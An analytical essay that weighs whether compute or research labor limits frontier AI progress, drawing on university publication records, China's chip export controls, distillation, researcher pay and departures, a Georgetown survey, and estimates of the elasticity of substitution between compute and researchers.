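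Contrary to the strong claim, universities without an early computer kept publishing, even in calculation-heavy fields. Having a computer increased the number of papers by 15%, though the machine was far faster than any person with a desk calculator. But only about 3% of the papers Aldighieri and Malpassi classified used or mentioned computers, so the effects on particular problems were much larger than the average.

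In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published a complete method for forecasting the weather by calculation, but it was useless in practice because nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough. He imagined a hall of 64,000 people working by hand to keep pace with the weather. The first successful numerical forecast came in 1950, when Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjörtoft and John von Neumann ran one on ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

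Forecasting stalled for 28 years with the idea already in print, while physics as a whole carried on, so whether labor stalls without compute depends on the problem. If improving frontier models is mostly like forecasting, with plenty of good ideas that nobody has the compute to try, the strong claim could be nearly right for frontier AI even though it's wrong for science in general. But today's models use university methods such as RMSNorm, which someone could find using a single gaming GPU, and this suggests that at least part of the work is different.

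### Chip export controls

Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips, and it refuses licenses for China by default. China kept its researchers but lost legal access to the best hardware, which is close to the experiment needed for step 4 of the argument.

Chinese companies have still obtained compute despite the controls. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Chinese buyers getting restricted chips through smuggling, obscure vendors and resale from third countries. Some companies had also stocked up. According to eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now*, DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia H800s that it had bought before the rules tightened. Others used weaker chips that were still legal. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which focuses on Tencent and its Hunyuan-Large model, argues that better training software let Chinese laboratories build state-of-the-art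 models on chips such as Nvidia's H20. Nobody outside these companies knows exactly how much compute the controls took away, so it isn't possible to say how much output China lost per missing chip.

There is also no obvious comparison group. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces Chinese open models, publications and patents as the controls tightened, but doesn't estimate what would have happened without the controls. China was promoting open-source AI before the controls escalated, so some of the later growth would probably have come anyway. The controls may also have reduced contact with American researchers, which could hurt Chinese research even if no chips were blocked.

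Chinese AI research didn't stall, but this is only slight evidence against the strong claim, because that claim is about fixed compute and China's compute kept growing.

### Ai2, between the universities and the companies

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a nonprofit in Seattle that works somewhat like a very well-equipped university department. It publishes its Olmo models along with their training data and code. It also gives NAIRR's users access to Dolma, which, according to NSF, was the largest open dataset for pretraining language models when the pilot began.

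The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Pretraining took a little over 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a quarter of the estimate for R1. A Harvard researcher with 16 H100s would need around six years to do the same pretraining run.

In the essay that supplied the R1 estimate, Epoch AI's Anson Ho reports that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Ai2 is a nonprofit, so a nonprofit with enough chips can evidently compete with companies at a given model size. But Ai2 also has professional engineers and a staff that works together on one large project, so its success doesn't show how much chips alone matter. Its success also depended partly on other people's compute, because its training process included distillation,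 which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Chinese AI companies are in some ways a better comparison than universities because they have more in common with OpenAI and Anthropic. They employ engineers, collect their own data and try to build the best model they can. The compute gap is still large. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI.

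The best downloadable models aren't far behind the best closed ones that the public can use. Sebastian Raschka estimated the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six.

A three-month lag is impressive because, by a rough calculation, a company with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should be seven or eight months behind. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods and data add another factor of ten per year, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 40-fold a year and takes seven to eight months to grow tenfold. The expected lag is 13 months at the low end of Epoch AI's range, where methods and data add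 only a factor of two per year, and five months at the high end.

If Moonshot has about a tenth of the leaders' compute, it is closer to them than you would expect from its chips alone. But the tenfold figure describes MiniMax and Zhipu AI, so it may not apply to Moonshot. The lag would be longer than it appears if the leading companies are holding back stronger models, or if Kimi does better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

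One explanation for the short lag is that the smaller companies are better at finding new methods. DeepSeek has a strong record of this. It developed MLA, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, and GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other. Ho suggests that a shortage of chips may even encourage such work, because companies risk less by trying an unproven idea in a small training run than in a giant one. But he expects the richer companies to find more new methods overall.

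### Copying and distillation

Two other explanations for the short lag depend on the leaders' compute. One is that other companies copy the leaders. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic built one in about two weeks.

Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard test of predicted protein shapes, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. They trained it for four weeks on 64 V100s. Ho estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 took. He seems to assume that the team didn't use the V100's specialized circuits for matrix arithmetic, which are about four times as fast. If they did, RoseTTAFold may have taken more compute than AlphaFold 2. Either way, a university group came close to a landmark result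 on hardware that some universities could afford, but only after DeepMind had shown that the problem was solvable and outlined its approach.

Copying doesn't obviously favor companies with few chips. OpenAI and DeepSeek can read each other's papers equally easily. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend most of their compute on experiments, so whatever they learn from others, they still have to work out details themselves.

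Distillation is more one-sided, because the developer of the weaker model gains the most. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples written by R1 to train smaller models that Alibaba had released, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (school contest problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
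| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a researcher with 16 H100s could do in a day and a half. Training R1 would have taken the same researcher 20 years. The shorter run is enough only because DeepSeek had already trained R1 and Alibaba had already trained the model that learned from it.

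The savings from distillation look smaller on a wider range of tasks. Ho finds that distillation reduced pretraining compute by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Distilled models may also do worse on questions unlike those in the usual benchmarks, and very small models can't hold all the information in a large one. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by several times but doesn't close it.

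That would be enough to explain the lag in the calculation above. If distillation makes a tenfold gap act like a threefold one, the expected lag falls from seven or eight months to between three and four. Moonshot's researchers might then be no more productive per chip than OpenAI's.

Sources disagree about whether it happened on that scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Ho estimates that these could have produced 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation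 was one factor among several.

The Chinese companies therefore show that able people with a tenth of the compute can stay close to a frontier that others are advancing. We can't infer from this how fast the same people would progress if they were in the lead, with nothing to copy and no stronger model to learn from. A company that uses AI researchers to advance the frontier would be in that harder position.

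### Companies with plenty of chips that fell behind

Having enough compute doesn't guarantee a company a place at the frontier, as Elon Musk's xAI shows. In discussing why the most compute doesn't always produce the best model, Epoch AI cites xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as models that are probably inefficient for their size. xAI was still trailing in November 2026, when Musk said that its upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*, November 2026).

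Meta had more chips than nearly anyone, and academics used its Llama models more than any others in the papers Hao and colleagues studied. It then ran into trouble with Llama 4, and by 2025 its leaders were reportedly discussing whether to abandon Behemoth, the largest version, and develop a closed model instead. Meta responded with a hiring spree, which suggests its leaders thought they lacked the right people rather than chips.

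Both cases fit the view that compute and research labor are complements. xAI and Meta gained little from their chips because they lacked the methods to use them well, and MiniMax, which has good methods, still needs more chips to reach the frontier. But xAI and Meta count against the view that every large AI company is limited mainly by compute, because either could probably have made much better models with the chips it already had if it had known what OpenAI and Anthropic knew.

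## Could pay, data, engineers or incentives explain the decline instead?

Meta's hiring spree suggests that a laboratory needs people as well as chips, and universities have been losing people to companies like Meta for over a decade. Universities also have less data and fewer engineers than companies, and different reasons for doing research. Any of these could have reduced academia's share of frontier advances even if every professor had as many chips as a researcher at OpenAI.

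How such a cause affects the argument depends on whether it is a confounder or a channel. A confounder is a separate cause that happens to accompany the shortage of compute. Pay is a confounder if professors leave because companies pay more, and would leave even if their universities had plenty of chips. A channel is a step through which compute has its effect. If professors leave because they don't have the chips to run the experiments they want, their departures are a channel.

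Suppose a department has 10 exceptional researchers who each find one useful method a year, and 90 others who find three a year between them. The ten leave, and output falls from 13 methods a year to 3. The shortage of chips caused the fall if they left to get more chips, but not if they left for money. Neither case shows what the ten would have found if they had stayed and worked with few chips, which is what we would need to know to test step 4 of the argument, that research stalls without compute. So if researchers leave because of a chip shortage, that is a good reason to buy universities more chips, but it doesn't support step 4.

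### Pay and departures

In 2004, about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work for companies. By 2020, almost 70% did. By the late 2010s, companies were also hiring about eight times as many AI faculty away from universities as in 2006.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of AlexNet, the neural network with which Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The next year Hinton sold their startup to Google, and all three went to work there. Toronto probably produced fewer frontier advances after 2013 than before, but a shortage of chips wouldn't explain the whole decline, because these three researchers had gone to Google.

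To see how common such moves are, Akcigit and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021. The share working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay at the top diverged enormously:

| Annual earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers (2015 dollars) | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
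| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | $1.55 million |

The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares, so the real gap was larger. The data end before ChatGPT, and competition for AI researchers has become fiercer since then. The gap is much smaller among ordinary researchers. Those who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities.

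In the 2010s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, about half of a group of young researchers would leave within ten years. Researchers who work on deep learning or whose papers have had more impact are more likely to leave, so universities have been losing many of the researchers best placed to find frontier methods.

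The shift in researcher numbers can't by itself explain academia's decline, though. Universities' share of AI researchers fell by about two-fifths between 2001 and 2019, from 52% to 32%, while their share of large-scale models fell by more than four-fifths in about ten years. Universities also hired more new AI PhDs than before, although companies hired many more. According to Stanford HAI, an average of 53 a year took academic jobs in the United States and Canada from 2010 to 2015, and 68 a year from 2016 to 2021. Departures could explain most of the decline only if a few exceptional people matter a great deal. That is plausible, since one academic, Rico Sennrich, helped develop two of the seven university methods on Barnett's list.

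The share of new AI PhDs going to industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, or 63% if one includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. Companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that the share going to industry "has stayed flat," but its chart shows that this is true only of the number.

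Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. It does for new graduates, but it doesn't show whether the most able are staying, and it leaves out established professors. In the September essay *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and the economist Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies. They point out that company researchers work with models months ahead of those available to the public. A university can't match that attraction by raising salaries.

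Tracking researchers who move from universities to industry could help show whether universities declined because they lost talent or because they lacked chips. If the cause was lost talent, these researchers should have been finding frontier methods before they left, and should find about as many afterward. If the cause was a lack of chips, they should find far more once they have enough chips.

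Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and receiving more than six times as many patents. Neither number measures advances in frontier methods, since a researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing may be discovering more than before.

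In the same records, the share of young academics moving each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while moves to other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues describe the large firms as rich in compute, which suggests that some academics may have left to get it. Those departures would then be partly an effect of academia's lack of compute rather than a separate explanation for its decline. But the researchers measured the age and size of firms, not their chips. Firms also had to be at least 20 years old to count as established. Google reached that age only in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google moving into the category, and Meta was too young to count.

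### Data

A university with plenty of chips would still lack much of the data that companies train on. Companies collect data from their users and pay experts to write examples. They also build or buy training environments, where a model attempts simulated tasks, such as fixing a bug, and software scores the attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and Surge AI, a data supplier, has had revenue of over $1 billion. For comparison, a computing department near the top of the American range spends about $45 million a year on all of its research, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*.

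This matters more if most of the progress comes from data. Ho argues that it does in the Epoch AI essay that puts the field's efficiency gains at about tenfold a year. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, methods and data together should have become about a million times as efficient over that period. Ho doubts that the differences between the two models' designs are large enough to explain a factor of a million.

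He draws on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers used to train models on raw web text but now use heavily filtered text, much of it generated by other models to teach the skills developers want. Such data can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with only 3% of the compute.

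Ho isn't fully convinced that better data explains how fast AI has progressed, because some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still find very fast progress. But he notes that models improved a lot in a recent year when training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than methods whose gains depend on scale do.

If Ho is right, method counts like Barnett's leave out much of what separates companies from universities, because an academic who invented several methods on Barnett's list would still be far behind companies on data.

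Some of the gap in data is a confounder, because a company can pay doctors and programmers to write examples without using any chips. But much of it results from differences in compute. Generating billions of tokens of text with a strong model takes a lot of compute. So does finding out which data works best, because developers have to train models to test it, and small experiments are a poor guide.

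Public datasets partly test whether data explains the decline, because they give everyone the same data without changing anyone's chips. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled pictures, became available to researchers in 2009, and AlexNet won the contest based on it three years later. This suggests that data matters, but researchers had also just learned to train large networks on GPUs, so we can't attribute the win to data alone.

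Free text for pretraining has had a smaller effect. Ai2's Dolma dataset has been available since the national AI resource began its pilot, yet universities produced only one notable model without partners in 2025. So a lack of text probably isn't what keeps academics from pretraining large models. A lack of data could still be a serious obstacle in post-training, where companies keep their best data private.

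### Engineers

Training a frontier model means splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Companies employ specialists in distributed computing to keep those chips busy and recover when some fail. An academic project is more likely to depend on a few students who are learning as they go. The typical project in the survey by Hao and colleagues had four contributors. Only 1.5% of the papers they classified were mainly about software tools, so few researchers at these conferences were publishing the kind of work large training runs depend on.

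In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how much good engineering helps at university scale. They estimated how long well-known models would each take to train on the GPUs that academics have, first with default software settings and then with the best combination of methods for saving time and memory.

One of the models, Pythia-1B, has a billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s, training would take 41 days with the default settings and 18 with the best ones. Across all the Pythia models that could run with either, the best settings were 4.3 times as fast on average. The default settings failed in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and hardware, but every combination worked with good settings and at least two GPUs.

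The best settings are hard to predict. Methods that save memory usually slow training, but sometimes the freed memory lets each GPU handle more examples at once, which speeds up training overall. The team tried nearly 3,000 configurations, using about 2,000 GPU-hours, and released its code so others wouldn't have to repeat the search.

A group that knows these methods can therefore do as much with one GPU as a group that doesn't can do with four, so some of the apparent shortage of compute is a shortage of skill. But a factor of four is small compared with the gap in chips per researcher, which is probably a factor of between ten and a few hundred. Company engineers also use these methods, so learning them only keeps an academic from falling further behind.

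Ai2 and DeepSeek have professional engineers and have built much stronger models than any university, but they also have far more chips, so their success doesn't show whether engineers or chips made the difference. A funder could test this by giving some laboratories two research engineers each and giving similar laboratories GPUs that cost the same. If academia lacks engineers, the first group should find more new methods. If the shortage is of chips, the added engineers should soon have the existing hardware running at full speed and have little left to do.

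### Incentives

A PhD student needs to publish new ideas as first author, ideally several times in about five years. Spending two of those years as one of 40 people on a training run would bring little credit, even if the model turned out very well. Companies can pay people to clean data or fix crashes for as long as a project needs it.

Professors have to win grants. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* describes how universities often treat grants as a sign of research success, which gives professors a reason to study whatever attracts funding. Grants have also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26%, and made about 20% fewer new grants. Professors who write more proposals have less time for research, and more GPUs wouldn't give them that time back.

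Akcigit and colleagues followed researchers who switched from writing papers to filing patents soon after they changed jobs. The researchers' training had not changed, so the switch shows how much an employer's incentives can matter. If frontier methods depend on unglamorous work that nobody publishes, academics may produce few of them simply because their careers depend on publishing.

However, universities also rewarded novelty and first authorship in the early 2010s, when they made most of the large-scale models, so these incentives can't explain the decline by themselves. They could still have become more harmful as projects grew. Wanting to be first author did no harm when two students could build a leading model, but it does now that a model takes hundreds of people. On this account, the growth in compute started the decline, and academic incentives made it worse.

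Some academics avoid the frontier on purpose, so for them a small share of frontier advances isn't a failure. One researcher said in a survey that they choose projects that don't need much compute, and added that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas."

It's hard to know how many academics feel this way, because people can come to prefer the work they're able to do. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper at the leading machine learning conference ICML, argues that unequal access to compute affects which questions researchers ask. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude from their survey that most academics would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware.

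If lack of compute is the main constraint, academics who receive a lot of it should move toward pretraining and other frontier work. If incentives or personal interests dominate, they should do more of what they already do. The projects that the National Science Foundation highlights, such as those on crop pests and cancer treatment, fit the second prediction. But a public program may choose projects with useful applications, and it hands out too little compute for frontier work anyway.

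### The Georgetown survey

In mid-2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in the United States about what holds them back. Its report, published the next year, concluded that compute was not their main constraint. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the same survey in more detail, using 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

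To find respondents, the team collected 27,172 email addresses of people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It added 3,894 people in industry, found mainly through LinkedIn. If everyone on both lists received the survey, fewer than 2% answered. About two-thirds of those who finished it worked in academia and 29% in industry.

Respondents picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field and rated what had made it succeed. They also said what they would spend on first if their budget doubled.

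| | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the project's success | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First priority for a doubled budget | 52% | about a fifth | about a fifth |

The wording of the options may have raised talent's rating, because almost any research project needs "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills," while many don't need "large amounts of compute" or "unique data." The 52% in the second row also combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers. A high rating for importance also doesn't show that talent is scarce.

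That makes the questions about abandoned plans more useful. Over the previous two years, researchers had rejected or given up projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, and only 43% had never rejected one over compute. A shortage of compute therefore affected a lot of research, even if other shortages stopped projects more often.

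Academics and company researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had spent less money on compute, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully in the GPU-hours they had used for their most compute-intensive projects. Academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access, but they were no more worried about the future.

Measuring compute in GPU-hours can hide a large gap, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. An hour on an RTX 3090, a desktop card popular with academics, counts the same as an hour on an A100, which has more than four times the peak speed, according to figures from Khandelwal and colleagues.

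The respondents also expected compute to matter less in the future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. CSET warned that researchers might be overrating their own importance, according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

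### Why the survey may mislead now

CSET sent out its main survey in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when foundation models were still a specialty. Hao and colleagues found that these models were the subject of only 2% of papers at eight leading conferences in 2022, but 35% in 2024. Most respondents who said talent mattered more than compute were therefore probably not working on the models this argument is about. Gelles and colleagues themselves say that compute constrained progress on large foundation models, but that this affected a small minority of researchers.

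The researchers who already used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough, and the academics among them worried more than the rest. These heavy users were also probably the respondents working closest to the frontier. So the survey is good evidence that a shortage of chips didn't hold back most AI research in 2022, but much weaker evidence about research on frontier models.

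A deeper problem with asking people what stops them is that a researcher with four GPUs usually doesn't consider a frontier training run, let alone reject one for lack of compute. Two of the survey's designers gave a similar explanation in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They had expected researchers to put compute above everything else, and came to think that academics with little of it had already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. People who had left universities to get more chips would also have answered as company researchers, so the academics' answers wouldn't reflect their frustration.

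Newer surveys give more weight to compute, but they are smaller or ask about different things. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 312 people who work on natural language processing and found disparities linked to seniority and to working in academia or industry.

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% had no way to train a model across several machines. One said the wait for GPUs could be two or three days, and another said waits were much longer during deadlines. Only 17% reported pretraining models with fewer than a billion parameters.

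Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and people who are unhappy with their computers are more likely to answer a survey about them. Their results show that many academics feel short of chips, which fits CSET's finding that academics often revise projects for that reason. But they didn't ask respondents to weigh compute against talent or data, so we can't tell from the survey whether academics would now put compute first.

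### Why the causes are hard to separate

A company that competes in AI buys compute, data and talent together. When OpenAI adopted a for-profit structure in 2019, it said it wanted to invest more in both compute and talent. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion. As a result, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. All three are correlated with more frontier advances, so an economist who compares universities with companies can't easily tell which is responsible.

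Having one of these inputs also helps a lab get the others. Good researchers want to work where they can test their ideas, and investors pay for chips when a company has good researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics lost the most ground in the subfields where papers mention compute most often, but those subfields also need the most data, and salaries there are the highest.

Departures to industry are probably a confounder for most academics, since most of those CSET surveyed didn't name compute as a major factor that could make them leave. But the respondents who used the most compute were more likely to call it important, so near the frontier, departures may be partly a channel through which a lack of compute reduces academia's share. Separating the two would require asking the people who left, and they might not know whether pay or compute drew them, since the same job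 offer usually brings more of both.

Combining Barnett's list with the Census data gives a rough test. If universities declined mainly because their best people left, they should do badly at finding every kind of method, but if they declined because they lacked chips, they should do badly only at finding methods that take a lot of compute.

In 2019, universities employed 32% of the AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked. Universities supplied 5 of Barnett's 14 low-compute methods, or 36%, which is close to their share of researchers. Companies, which employed about two-thirds of the researchers, found the other nine. But universities supplied only 2 of the 22 methods that took more compute, when a proportional share would be 7. Barnett's sources favor recent work by Meta and DeepSeek, but the pattern remains when the methods from 2024 are left out, with universities supplying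 1 of the remaining 14 higher-compute methods.

This supports the middle claim, that researchers find fewer frontier methods when they have little compute, and it suggests that lost talent isn't the main reason for academia's small share. But the numbers are small, and the comparison is crude because the Census data cover only the United States, count everyone outside universities as industry, and include many people who never worked on language models. Barnett's list also leaves out companies' secret methods, many of which may have taken little compute to develop.

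The test also can't distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of engineers as the cause of the decline. Developing a method for training across thousands of GPUs takes both the GPUs and people who know how to run them, and universities are short of both.

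## What does the university record say about trading labor for compute?

Universities could produce few frontier methods because they lack chips, engineers or interest. The strong claim is about something narrower, the effect of adding researchers while compute stays fixed. Economists have long asked the same thing about factories: how much more will a plant make if it hires workers but buys no machines? They often answer with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function, and both sides of the argument about AI research use it too:

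Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, such as how fast methods improve. K is experiment compute and L is research labor. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute counts relative to labor. The exponent r, which can't be above 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. If we measure everything relative to a company today, its K and L are both 1, so its output is also 1, whatever a and r are.

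The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Suppose it is 2, and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. A company that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will then use 2% more chips per researcher. The formula behaves differently depending on whether r is above, at or below zero:

- When r is above 0, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. Enough labor can produce any amount of output, even with no chips at all.
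- As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula turns into Y = K^a · L^(1 − a). Research then needs some of each input, but every doubling of labor adds the same percentage to output.
- When r is below 0, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements. With compute fixed, output can't rise above a^(1/r) · K, however many researchers there are.

### Ten times the researchers, a hundredth of the chips

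Suppose a university sector has ten times as many researchers as the company (L = 10) and a hundredth of its chips (K = 0.01), and a is 0.5. If r is −0.2, then K^r is 2.51 and L^r is 0.63. Their average is 1.57, and raising that to the power 1/r, or −5, gives 0.10, so the universities produce about a tenth as much as the company.

| r | Elasticity | University output (company = 1) | Gain if universities double their labor | Gain if the company doubles its labor |
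|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.66 | 96% | 46% |
| near 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 41% | 41% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 14% | 40% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05% | 33% |

Only the last row describes a stall. At r = −0.2, each academic produces about a hundredth as much as a company researcher, but doubling the number of academics still increases output by 14%. The middle claim, that researchers with little compute find fewer frontier methods per person, is true in every row; even at r = 0.5, an academic produces about a quarter as much as a company researcher. So we can't use evidence for that claim to determine which row is correct.

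Knowing the universities' total output wouldn't settle it either, because a and the number of academics who work on frontier problems are also uncertain. Each of these combinations gives universities about a tenth of the company's output:

| r | Weight on compute (a) | Academics working on the frontier | Gain if that group doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | all (L = 10) | 0.4% |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | all (L = 10) | 14% |
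| near 0 | 0.67 | all (L = 10) | 26% |
| near 0 | 0.5 | one in ten (L = 1) | 41% |

The low output alone is consistent with both the first row, which would support the strong claim, and the last row, which would count against it. To decide between them, we would need to see how output changes when labor grows and compute doesn't.

### An estimate from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Their tables report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the dates they list would give only 25.

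They didn't measure research output. Instead, they looked at how each company's mix of chips and people changed as prices changed, using this equation:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is average pay, p is the price of a unit of compute, ln is the natural logarithm and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the price of compute halves while pay stays the same. A company with an elasticity of 1 will double its compute per employee, which leaves the split of its budget unchanged. A company with a higher elasticity will more than double that ratio, and one with an elasticity near 0 will hardly change it.

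Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster than that relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers close substitutes. At that elasticity, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to pay.

They then tried a different definition of K. A test that was informative when frontier models were small may be too small to teach anyone much about today's, so they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

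E = x · (research compute / training compute)

If a company's research compute equals its training compute, it can run one experiment as large as its frontier models. The factor x accounts for what the company can learn from smaller experiments, and would be 1,000 if an experiment a thousandth of the size were just as informative.

With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true elasticity is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in a fixed proportion, like bus drivers and buses, and the strong claim is right.

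The two results differ because compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay. Companies still put a growing share of their money into compute. If compute is treated as the input, its price fell while its share of spending rose, as would happen if it could easily replace people. If experiments are treated as the input, their price and share of spending rose together, as would happen if people couldn't replace them.

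More data of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu's margins of error, which allow for their guesses about the data, give a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute version and anything up to about 0.7 for the experiment version. Because the ranges don't overlap, the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. The evidence on small experiments is mixed.

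Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each version. The data are better for raw compute. But if that version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. This is a reason to doubt the raw-compute figure of 2.58, but it doesn't show that the experiment version's −0.10 is correct, since that version could be wrong for other reasons.

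### How much of this is guesswork?

The weakest number is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They point out that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong." Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

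*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may define research differently, and a wrong ratio does no harm if it stays constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

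Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and support staff. Pay figures come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, but mostly from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, experiments |
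|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

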